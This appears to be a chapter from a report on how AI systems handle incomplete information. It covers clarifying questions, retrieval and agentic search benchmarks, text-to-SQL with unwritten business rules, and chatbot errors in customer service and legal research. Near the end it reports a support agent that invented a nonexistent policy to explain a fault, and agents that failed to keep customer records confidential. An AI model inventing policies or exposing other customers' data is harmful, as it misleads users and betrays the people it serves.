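The models said that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of the incomplete logic problems. But when two values were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified the exact set of missing values more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling the models how many values were missing helped only a little.

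A model like this might ask the sales director whether to use net or gross sales, then answer without asking about the comparison period. Huang and colleagues found that models often stopped asking too early, but that a poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking. With most models, when the first question failed to uncover missing information but the second succeeded, the model ended up with enough information almost as often as when the first question succeeded.

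These tests ask only about a set of defined values and, in most domains, let the model choose from a list. People's intentions are less clearly defined, so real questions are probably harder. The results also show why final accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model asks for missing information. On one set of multiple-choice medical questions, a model that had limited information about the patient and could not ask for more was still right about 60% of the time.

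### The cost of needless questions

A system that asked about every missing detail would be tiresome to use. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measured this burden in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, using simulated customer-service tasks with eight models. They gave each question one point, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, for example if the user had already given the answer. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges found the one with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time.

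| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

The agents kept 86–94% of their total task score under these limits, but this makes the limits look less harmful than they were, because agents earned much of the score without asking anything. The table's last column is the fairer measure, and it shows that limiting agents to one question removed half of the gain from asking.

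A model that asks more questions does not necessarily ask better ones. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. *Asking What Matters* (2026) likewise found that, for programming tasks, longer lists of questions did not consistently improve results and that users could answer a smaller share of the questions in them.

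Asking too few useful questions can be a bigger problem than asking too many poor ones. In the shopping tasks from Zhang and colleagues, agents with no limit on questions still found out only 31.1% of what the simulated customers wanted.

A system can reduce needless questions by asking only when the possible readings give different results. If the company's fiscal quarters matched calendar quarters, there would be no need to ask which kind the director meant. *CLARA* (2026), a system for questions about cancer-genetics data, analyses results to decide when to ask. In one test, it caught every question whose result depended on the reading, but it interrupted the user needlessly 13 times. A language-based alternative interrupted needlessly far less often but missed one question whose result depended on the reading. Which is better depends on whether a silent error is worse than the interruptions.

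Even good clarifying questions can make people check the answers that follow less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a requirement the person had been told to check. People who had first answered two clarifying questions accepted 52% of these faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for people who had not. They also spent an average of 55 seconds reading, compared with 81 seconds for the others.

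The answers they received did fit their stated preferences better, so some of the extra trust was reasonable. But they were more likely to accept a faulty answer when the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

A sales director who has just specified net sales may therefore be less likely to notice if the model uses gross sales. The model can make the error easier to catch by stating the measure and periods alongside the figures: "Net sales were $11.88 million in August–October 2026 and $11.00 million in May–July 2026, a rise of 8.0%."

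## Retrieval and search as ways of completing the prompt

A model needs facts to answer even a clear question, and people asking about a company often don't know which page of which document contains them. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses software to find relevant passages and add them to the prompt. If it picks the right ones, the model gets a complete prompt that nobody had to assemble by hand.

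### Seven steps from document to answer

Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, give this example from FinanceBench: "What is Amcor's year end FY2020 net AR (in USD millions)?" Net AR is accounts receivable, the money customers owe, less an allowance for those who won't pay. Amcor's balance sheet lists "Trade receivables, net" as 1,615.9 for June 2020 and 1,864.3 for June 2019, and the expected answer is 1,616. A basic RAG system takes seven steps to reach this answer and can lose the figure at any of them.

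1. Parse: software extracts the text from the PDF. If it jumbles the table, 1,615.9 may end up under 2019.
2. Split: the software cuts the text into chunks. Kobeissi and Langlais use chunks of 1,024 tokens that overlap by 128, so that a sentence at a boundary usually appears whole in one of them. A cut in the wrong place can still separate a figure from the heading that gives its year or unit.
3. Index: an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores the vectors. If nobody added the 2020 filing, the later steps can't find it.
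4. Search: the system converts the question into a vector too and looks for the chunks with the most similar ones. "Net AR" and "Trade receivables, net" have only one word in common, so a search that matches words may miss the line.
5. Rank: the system orders the candidates and keeps the best few, often five. Balance sheets from other years and other companies look much the same and can push the right one out.
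6. Insert: the system places the chunks it kept in the prompt with the question. If they don't all fit, it has to drop or shorten some.
7. Answer: the model reads the prompt and replies. It can still take 1,864.3 from the wrong column.

A mistake in any of the first six steps can leave the prompt incomplete. Such a prompt is often full of related text, which makes the model less likely to abstain.

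Developers can make some of these mistakes rarer. In *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, Shu, Liu and Xie (2026) indexed each table row as a separate passage with its column headings attached, so a figure kept its year. They also trained their search model on passages that are easy to confuse with the right one because they cover another year, a related measure, a single division instead of the whole company, or another company. This raised the share of relevant passages that appear in the top five results (recall) by 9.7 percentage points.

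### The right filing but the wrong page

Finding the right document is much easier than finding the right page in it. Kobeissi and Langlais measured the two separately on the 150 public FinanceBench questions, counting only the top five chunks. Some questions need several pages, so the last column shows the average share of needed pages that the search found.

| Search method | Found the right filing | Needed pages found |
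|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 32% | 7% |
| Embeddings | 88% | 34% |
| Word matching and embeddings combined | 61% | 23% |
| Embeddings, hypothetical passages and reranking | 93% | 46% |
| Page scorer trained on filings | 95% | 55% |
| Embeddings, searching only the right filing | 100% | 60% |

A language model writes the "hypothetical passages", four invented excerpts that might answer the question, and the system searches with the average of their vectors. The figures in the excerpts may be wrong, but they read more like a filing than the question does. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a chunk together, then picks the best five of 20 candidates. These additions raised page recall, the share of needed pages that the search found, from 34% to 46%. Plain embeddings reached 60% when the researchers supplied the right filing.

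Word matching did far worse than embeddings here, although it had done better on OKBench's news questions. Kobeissi and Langlais attribute this to the questions being worded differently from the formal language of filings. A chunk from the middle of a filing may also lack the company's name, which would be the most useful word to match.

Combining the two methods gave worse results than embeddings alone. A chunk's combined score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists it appears in. A chunk that is first in one list and absent from the other scores 1/61, or 0.016, while one that is tenth in both scores 2/70, or 0.029. A good result from embeddings can therefore rank below a mediocre one that both methods find. Developers who add a search method should check that it improves the results.

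The trained page scorer picks 20 promising pages before the system searches for chunks within them. On questions about financial metrics, the scorer found 81% of the needed pages, compared with 68% for embeddings restricted to the right filing. Financial statements have a predictable form, which probably makes them easier to learn. On earnings documents, the scorer found only 10%, compared with 36% for the best standard method, though only 14 questions used these documents. In the published version of the study, *Measuring and Closing the Retrieval Gap in Financial Question Answering* (2026), Kobeissi and Langlais conclude that no single strategy closes the gap uniformly.

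### Telling a retrieval problem from a reading problem

A RAG system's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its errors come from the search or from the model. It helps to split the questions into those for which the prompt had sufficient context and those for which it didn't:

accuracy = *s* × *a*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *a*₀

Here *s* is the share of questions with sufficient context, *a*₁ is the model's accuracy on those questions, and *a*₀ is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose *s* is 0.6, *a*₁ is 0.9 and *a*₀ is 0.4, which is within the 35–62% range that Joren and colleagues found for insufficient text. Accuracy is then 0.54 + 0.16, or 70%. If better retrieval raises *s* to 0.9 and nothing else changes, accuracy is 0.81 + 0.04, or 85%.

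The next table compares this system with another invented one that has the same accuracy for a different reason.

| | Poor retrieval | Poor reading |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with sufficient context (*s*) | 60% | 95% |
| Accuracy with sufficient context (*a*₁) | 90% | 72% |
| Accuracy without it (*a*₀) | 40% | 32% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy if *s* rose to 100% | 90% | 72% |
| Accuracy if *a*₁ rose to 100% | 76% | 97% |

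The company with poor retrieval should improve its search. Better search would barely help the company with poor reading, which needs a better model or better instructions. To find out which problem it has, a company can take a sample of real questions, label each prompt as sufficient or insufficient, and grade the answers. Labelling errors will put some prompts in the wrong group and make the result less clear.

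The jump from 70% to 85% assumes that *a*₁ and *a*₀ stay the same when retrieval improves, but they may not. An easy way to raise *s* is to put more passages in the prompt, but the extra text can make the model less accurate. If *a*₁ fell from 0.9 to 0.8 as *s* rose to 0.9, accuracy would be 76%.

The gain in accuracy also depends on which questions the better search helps with. Out of 100 questions, the original system had insufficient context for 40 and got 16 of those right. Suppose the new search supplies the missing context for 30 of the 40, and the model gets 27 of the 30 right. If the 30 include all 16 that were already right, overall accuracy rises only to 81%. If they include as few of the 16 as possible, it rises to 91%. On private company data, where *a*₀ is usually close to zero, the model gets few questions right without sufficient context, so the estimate should be more reliable.

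Kobeissi and Langlais's own system has both problems. They gave the chunks to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and checked its numbers on the 50 questions about financial metrics. It produced the right number 12% of the time with the best standard search, 30% with the page scorer, and 34% when the search covered only the exact pages. Better search more than doubled its accuracy, but perfect page search would still have left about two thirds of the answers wrong.

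### Agents that search again

A basic RAG system searches once and has to make do with what it finds. A person who opened the wrong filing would notice and look for another, and a search agent can do the same. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, describe a system from Microsoft that gives a reasoning model four tools:

- `search` looks through the whole collection. The model can try up to five wordings at once and gets up to ten results for each, with a snippet, title and file name.
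- `find` looks for words or phrases inside one document.
- `open` shows up to 1,800 lines of a document, starting at whatever line the model chooses.
- `summarize` records what the model has learned so far and clears away text it no longer needs.

For the Amcor question, an agent might search for "Amcor 2020 annual report", look for "receivables" in the filing, and open the balance sheet around the match to check the year and the unit. After each result, the model either uses another tool or answers. It can repeat this loop at most 15 times.

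Suresh and colleagues tested the system on the 150 FinanceBench questions with a collection of 84 filings. With GPT-5-mini, it answered 92% correctly, compared with 94% when they gave the same model the exact pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached about 92% as an agent. Conventional RAG scored about 24%, and another agent that used only keyword-search tools scored about 33%.

The two-point gap between the agent's score and the score with the exact pages is 3 questions out of 150 and could easily be chance. With *a*₁ at 0.94, the formula implies that the agent found sufficient context for about 96% of the questions if *a*₀ is 0.4, or 98% if *a*₀ is zero. Retrieval was close to a solved problem for this model and collection. However, the test doesn't include a closed-book score, so some answers may have come from what GPT-5-mini had learned about these well-known public filings. The collection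 was also smaller than the 360 documents that Islam and colleagues searched in 2023.

The difference between 24% and 92% is harder to interpret because Suresh and colleagues list no model for the conventional system, and a weaker model may account for part of the gap. The conventional system's exact score, 24.24%, also doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 150, so it may come from a different sample. On WixQA, a set of customer-support questions, the agent's lead was much smaller. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for factuality on the expert-written questions, compared with 0.85 for the best conventional system. Help articles are far shorter than filings, so answering these questions probably depends mostly on finding the right article.

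### Which parts of the agent matter

To find out where the gains come from, Suresh and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured the effect on BRIGHT, a set of difficult search questions from online forums. They didn't repeat this on FinanceBench. The score is recall for the top-ranked document, which measures whether the system found a right source but doesn't test its answers.

| System | Top-document recall | Tool calls per question |
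|---|---|---|
| One search, no agent | 8.4% | 1 |
| Full agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.6% | 4.5 |
| Full agent, GPT-5-mini | 43.5% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini without `summarize` | 43.3% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5-mini without searching by meaning in `find` | 46.3% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5-mini with one wording per search | 44.8% | 6.8 |

Letting the model search repeatedly and read documents accounted for nearly all of the gain. None of the ablations changed recall by more than 3 points, well within the reported margins of about 8 points. Searching with several wordings at once reduced tool calls by about two per question but didn't find better documents. Suresh and colleagues didn't test an agent without `open`, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reading whole documents.

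Suresh and colleagues report a 5.9-fold improvement from a single search to the Claude agent. That comparison starts from their own search engine, which is a weak baseline because Microsoft built it for speed and scale. The agent scored 1.8 times as high as the best embedding model they compared, which scored 27.8%.

The agents did badly on the part of BRIGHT where an answer draws on an average of about seven documents. This is partly due to the scoring, since the top-ranked document can be only one of the seven. But Suresh and colleagues also blame the agents' design, which steers the model towards reading a few promising documents closely. If an analyst needs every contract with a certain clause, an agent that stops after finding two good examples would give an incomplete answer.

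### What repeated searching costs

On FinanceBench, the agent used an average of 114,800 tokens per question, 7.8 times as many as a single search. That is about the length of one filing in the collection (117,000 tokens). A user who knows which filing to use could therefore paste in the whole document and use a similar number of tokens, but the model would then have to find the figure in a very long prompt.

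If the conventional system that scored 24% used as many tokens as Suresh and colleagues' single search, each extra correct answer required about 148,000 extra tokens. That is worthwhile for a figure an analyst would spend ten minutes looking up, but wasteful for a question a single search could have answered. Microsoft's system therefore sends simple questions to conventional RAG and complicated ones to the agent. Shu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on FinQA, another set of financial questions, and found that it cut costs by 41.3% and kept 98.2% of the accuracy, a loss of about 1.4 percentage points.

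A company choosing between the two approaches should compare an agent with a good conventional system rather than a basic one. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjetićanin and colleagues (2026) compare the performance and cost of agents with those of "enhanced" RAG, a fixed sequence of steps with a module added for each known weakness, such as poor matching between questions and documents or searches for questions the collection can't answer. They argue that it has been unclear when each approach is better, even though both have been adopted rapidly.

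The FinanceBench results don't settle this. Kobeissi and Langlais's hypothetical passages, reranker and page scorer are enhancements of this kind, but their small model struggled even when given the exact pages. Its 30% result doesn't show how GPT-5-mini would have done with the same passages. The agent also reads far more text than the five chunks, which total at most about 5,000 tokens. A fair test would run the same model in a good fixed pipeline and as an agent, then compare accuracy at several levels of spending.

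### Answers with and without web search

Web search extends the collection to everything online. For short factual questions, it nearly solves the problem of missing facts. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, where models without documents often do very badly. About 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

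Search also narrows the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores from the FACTS tests that Google published in December 2025:

| | Closed-book test | Search test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.5 by 46 points when answering from memory but by only 11 with search. All models probably do much better when they can search, as Hacks/Hackers concludes from the scores, but the two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure the gain from searching.

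HalluHard asks the same opening questions with and without search, and it requires much more detailed answers. Its 950 opening questions cover law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. A judging system extracts individual claims, downloads the cited sources, including PDFs, and checks whether each source is real and correctly described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

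To limit costs, Fan and colleagues judged up to five claims per answer in 100 conversations in each area except programming. For programming, they calculated the share of answers that used software packages or functions that don't exist. The next table gives the hallucination rates.

| | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
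| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Claude's 30.2% was the best result. In three of the four areas, the rate is a share of claims rather than questions, and a true claim counts as a hallucination if its citation doesn't support it. The rates without search are high partly because the model has to remember both a source and its contents. These models date from the winter of 2025–26, and newer ones may do better.

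The judging also adds some uncertainty. On about 120 claims from the research questions, the judging system's verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched the human annotators' judgments 87.9% of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

### A real source that doesn't support the claim

Most of the remaining failures on the research questions were claims that the cited source didn't support.

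| Research questions | Source wrong or nonexistent | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, both models nearly always cited a real source, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims went beyond what the source supported. One example in the study is a claim that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct, but SimpleQA's creators wanted answers that don't change over time. A reader who checks only that the paper exists would miss the error.

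Fan and colleagues think one reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models can't open from search results. A model that has only a paper's title and a snippet must fill in the details, so its prompt is incomplete even though the search succeeded. Claude cited more encyclopaedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, so Claude's lower rate may reflect its choice of easier sources as well as more careful reading.

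### How search can add errors

In the HalluHard table, the hallucination rate rose with search for GPT-5.2 in law and for Claude in programming. Both rises are small enough to be chance, so they aren't good evidence that search did harm. They do show that a model with web access isn't reliably more accurate in every field.

Search can still do harm by bringing in the kinds of misleading text described earlier, such as a page about the right company but the wrong year. If a page is false or out of date, the model can give a wrong answer with an accurate citation. HalluHard probably misses many of these errors, because Fan and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of grounding and treat stale information and irrelevant search results as separate problems. Since this definition also counts true claims that lack grounding, HalluHard's rates could overestimate or underestimate how often models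 make false claims.

A wrong source can also affect later answers, because it stays in the conversation. Depending on the model, 3–20% of the incorrect references in models' first answers on HalluHard reappeared later. In each HalluHard area that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on.

Agents can also lose information they have already found. When a conversation in Microsoft's system reaches 128,000 tokens, the model chooses which sources to keep and the software deletes the rest, including any facts the model wrongly judged it wouldn't need. If the agent hasn't answered after 15 rounds, the system makes it respond with whatever information it has. The prompt is most likely to be incomplete at that point, so the final instruction should allow the agent to report which documents it searched and what it couldn't find.

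## Failures in business databases, company policies and professional research

Search can find a fact only if somebody has written it down. Companies often have no written record of what counts as an active customer, or of which of two travel policies is in force, because the people who need this information already know it. A model without it tends to assume whatever is usual elsewhere, and the resulting answer looks normal.

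### How a question becomes a database query

A database stores records in tables with named columns. To answer a question such as "How many active customers did we have last quarter?", a model usually receives the question and the schema, a list of the tables and columns. The model picks the columns that seem relevant and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. Researchers call this step "text-to-SQL". The database runs the query and returns a result, which the model puts into a sentence.

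Suppose someone asks this question on 1 October 2026, and the company has five customers.

| Customer | status | type | last_paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | A | Retail | 14 August 2026 |
| 102 | A | Retail | 3 February 2026 |
| 103 | A | Staff | 20 September 2026 |
| 104 | A | Retail | (never) |
| 105 | S | Retail | 2 July 2026 |

The model may guess that "A" stands for "active" and write:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE status = 'A'`

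The result is 4. But in this company "A" means only that the customer can log in. The finance department counts customers as active if they paid an invoice during the quarter and are not staff, which needs a different query:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE last_paid >= '2026-07-01' AND type <> 'Staff'`

This time the result is 2, for customers 101 and 105. Both queries run without errors, and the schema doesn't show which one the finance department would use. A column called `net_revenue` has the same problem, since "net" could mean after tax, returns, discounts or sales commissions. As with the question about sales growth, a database can contain all the data needed for an answer without defining the terms.

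### What background knowledge adds

*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such definitions help. Its benchmark, BIRD, has 12,751 questions about 95 databases. For questions that need it, annotators wrote a short note of background knowledge, such as a formula or the meaning of a code. In a basketball database, for example, a "center" is a player whose `pos` column contains "C".

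The researchers tested models with and without these notes. A query counted as correct if it returned the same result as the annotators' query.

| | Without background knowledge | With it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.8% | 39.3% |
| Claude 2 | 34.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 54.9% |
| People | 72.4% | 93.0% |

GPT-4 and the human participants both gained about 20 points from the notes, so the missing knowledge was a problem for people too. The notes removed about three quarters of the human errors but less than a third of GPT-4's. In a sample of ChatGPT's errors, 17.6% came from misreading the note, for example by copying a formula into the query in a form SQL doesn't accept.

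These models are long out of date, and later work has raised doubts about the answer key. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, report errors or ambiguities in 52.8% of 498 questions from BIRD's development set. They corrected 100 questions from the full development set and retested 16 systems. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first.

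Sometimes the supplied knowledge was wrong. One question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, and the note equates those grades with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. The answer key makes the same mistake, so a model is marked right for following the note and could be marked wrong for correctly leaving out kindergarten. Notes like this may exaggerate the benefit of background knowledge, although the audit doesn't show by how much.

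### Adding a knowledge graph to an insurance database

A more elaborate way to supply definitions is a knowledge graph, which describes a business as a network of concepts and relationships. In insurance, for example, a policy has a holder and a claim is made under a policy. Mappings connect each concept to the right table and column.

*A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance database, using 13 tables from a standard industry design. In one condition, GPT-4 received the schema and wrote SQL. In the other, it received a description of the concepts and wrote queries in SPARQL, a language for graphs, and software translated those queries into SQL.

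| Questions | SQL | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| All 43 | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Simple reports, up to four tables | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Business metrics, up to four tables | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Simple reports, more than four tables | 0% | 35.7% |
| Business metrics, more than four tables | 0% | 38.5% |

One question asks for each claim's number and its opening and closing dates. For the claim number, GPT-4 returned the column `Claim_Identifier`, which holds the database's internal number, instead of `company_claim_number`, which holds the number that staff and customers use. The dates were right, so a reader who didn't know the format of claim numbers could easily miss the mistake.

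GPT-4 also invented columns, filtered on values that weren't in the database and linked tables incorrectly. An invented column is the least dangerous of these errors because the database rejects the query. A filter on a nonexistent value may return zero, which a user could mistake for a real answer. An incorrect link can produce a plausible total that counts some payments twice.

The study is good evidence that business context helps, but weaker evidence that it has to take the form of a graph. The SQL prompt contained only the schema, and adding a written explanation of the columns might have produced some of the same gain. Employees of data.world, whose platform ran the queries, conducted the study, and they tested only GPT-4 with one simple prompt. Even with the graph, almost half of the answers were wrong.

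### Larger databases and longer rules

Real company databases are often much larger and less tidy. Some of the missing information is about how tables connect. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system that learns these connections from queries that staff have already written. At Amazon, it extracted 1,847 links between tables. BEAVER, a public test built from private company databases, had no past queries to learn from, so the system used the documentation and inferred 1,113 links beyond the 127 that the databases declared.

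Past queries may also show how staff define their terms. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) describes a method that uses records of past use to improve the context a model receives. The method had a smaller effect on BEAVER, which lacks such records, but the sample was too small to measure the difference reliably.

In *ESQ-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy was 79.8% on the first tier of questions and 57.2% on the third, which uses more complex databases. Failures were most closely associated with the number of tables a query had to join and the share of old-style column names. The paper recommends adding comments to the most ambiguous tables first. This is sensible and takes little work, but the study didn't test it because none of its six databases had any documentation.

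A correct result doesn't prove that the query was right. Of the 75 queries that passed in the first tier, 69 used a different approach from the reference query. Many of these may be valid alternatives, since *BenchPress* (2025) notes that several queries can often answer the same question in MIT's data warehouse. But a wrong query can also give the right number by chance on one day's data. In the earlier example, both definitions of "active" would give 2 if customers 103 and 104 didn't exist, customer 102 had paid in August, and customer 105 had never paid.

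*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of unwritten business rules. It contains 1,066 questions drawn from one company's records in areas such as finance, treasury and human resources. Experts judged that 96% of the questions required knowledge that was in neither the question nor the database schema. The test includes company documents written to explain the rules, and short extracts containing only the rules each question needed.

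The best system was Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code is a coding agent that can run a query, look at the result and try again. Liao and colleagues also had experts answer 212 of the questions.

| Information supplied | Claude Code, all questions | Claude Code, 212 questions | Experts, same 212 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 6.8% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| With the company document | 15.9% | 14.6% | 46.2% |
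| With the relevant rules only | 21.4% | 20.3% | 84.0% |

With the relevant rules, the experts answered most of the questions, so the rules evidently contained most of what was missing. Claude Code also improved but still got about four in five wrong. It had to both find the rule and turn it into a correct query, often a very long one. The documents averaged about 3,600 to 5,300 tokens, depending on the area, which is far shorter than a company filing.

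Even with the relevant rules, every system scored close to zero on the finance questions, which make up a third of the test. Excluding those questions, Claude Code would have scored about 32% with the rules. An answer counts as correct only if the whole table of results matches, so a user might accept some answers that were marked wrong. Newer models may do better than those from early 2026.

In 982 failures by another model, Qwen 3.6 Max, the most common fault was a wrong filter (54.6%), as in the active-customer example. Another 14.4% had the wrong scope, such as the wrong period or business unit. These errors rarely stop a query from running.

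### Documents that look alike

Company documents contain more explanation than databases, but they often exist in several similar versions. Suppose a shared folder holds a 2024 travel policy with a hotel limit of €150 a night and a 2026 policy with a limit of €180. An employee asks what the limit is, and the search returns the old policy because its wording is closer to the question. The model answers €150 and cites a genuine company document. A person would notice the error only if they knew that a newer policy existed.

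Similar products cause the same kind of error. Documents from the bank UBS include separate factsheets for the funds "Vitainvest Swiss 75 Sustainable U" and "Vitainvest World 25 Sustainable U". The first fund has a management fee of 1.20%. If the passage with that fee doesn't name the fund, the model could give the same fee for the other fund.

Samuelsen, Nyström and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk in *MimirRAG* by labelling each filing with its company, report type and date before anyone searches. Their system answered 89.3% of the FinanceBench questions correctly, and they found that the labels were among the three features that mattered most. For company policies, the label should also show which version is in force, because the newest file could be a draft.

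The UBS documents come from FinDoc-RAG, a test in *Assessing RAG System Capabilities on Financial Documents* by Lithgow-Serrano, Kletz and colleagues. The test has more than 600 questions about 46 documents, including product descriptions, legal policies and marketing brochures. In the abstract, the best systems have an accuracy of 0.91 on extracting facts and 0.44 on combining documents, but in the conclusion these figures are 0.84 and 0.31. The next table uses the paper's detailed results because the abstract's 0.91 for extracting facts doesn't appear in them.

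| Type of question | Standard search by meaning | RAPTOR | GraphRAG | GFM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact from a long report (182 questions) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Quotes from three or more documents (24) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Quotes from every document in a group (21) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

RAPTOR adds summaries of related passages, and the last two systems build knowledge graphs from the documents. All four systems did much worse when the answer was spread over several files. A model that finds only two of four relevant documents can still write a comparison that looks complete, with no sign that two are missing.

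The two graph systems did worst on these questions, although a graph had helped greatly with the insurance database. One likely reason is that people designed the insurance graph, while a model extracted these graphs from the text. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write the answers, and the two harder groups contain only 45 questions. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what the best current systems can do.

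### Financial research with newer systems

*FinanceComplexQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests newer systems with 2,026 questions in Chinese and English about 1,009 documents, such as company reports, investment research and compliance records. A typical question requires a model to combine a table with the text around it and explain what the figures mean.

On the English questions, GPT-5.5 scored 59.9 out of 100 with a simple retrieval system and 69.2 as an agent that could inspect documents and revise its answer. On government fiscal bulletins, which link policies to amounts and periods, the scores were 41.5 and 70.4, respectively. The agent used more than three times as many tokens as the retrieval system.

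The errors were often small slips with large effects. Systems read a figure from the wrong period, lost a minus sign, or used the company-wide total when the question was about one division. They also added plausible claims about the industry that the documents didn't support.

An answer could also be faithful to its sources but incomplete or inaccurate. On Chinese planning questions, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96 for faithfulness, but 68 for covering the required points and 54 for accuracy.

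The benchmark's grading should be treated with caution. In a human check of 50 questions per group, one group scored 92 for correctness and completeness, but two others scored 0 and 2. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some reference answers may need recalibration. The group that scored 0 worked on the fiscal bulletins, where the GPT-5.5 agent had scored 70, so something probably went wrong with the reference answers or the check. The researchers also rewrote questions that depended on private knowledge so that the documents contained enough evidence to answer them. The scores therefore measure how well systems use written information, and a company with unwritten rules should expect worse results.

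### Customer service

In customer service, the missing information is often a condition or exception in the company's policy. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled.

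The chatbot's reply linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out refunds for completed trips. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for a refund afterwards, but Air Canada refused. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information and that Moffatt could have followed the link.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline is responsible for all information on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

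Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model. People often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination, but it is better evidence about liability for chatbot errors than about their causes.

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming tool, complained that it logged them out when they switched between computers. The company's AI support agent told one of them that a new policy limited each subscription to a single device. Co-founder Michael Truell apologized publicly and confirmed that no such policy existed. The agent had invented it to explain a technical fault. It would have been less likely to invent a policy if it had been given a list of current policies and told to pass unexplained problems to a person.

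CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark that Salesforce researchers published in 2025, measures how often agents complete sales and customer-service tasks in a simulated company. The leading agents completed about 58% of the tasks when they had the whole request at the start, but only about 35% when they had to get details from the customer over several messages. They did best at following set workflows, where the top agents succeeded more than 83% of the time.

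The agents also almost never treated information as confidential unless the prompt told them to. Adding that instruction helped, but the agents then often completed fewer tasks. Companies may forget to write down this rule too, because a new employee would know without being told not to read out another customer's records. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Legal research tools sold as grounded

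Lawyers need current law from the right court, so legal publishers sell tools that search the publishers' databases and cite what they find. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, 2024) tested three of these tools and compared them with GPT-4.

One study used 202 legal questions, some of which contained a false premise. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or its cited source didn't support it.

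| Tool | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% |
| GPT-4, without legal search | 43% |

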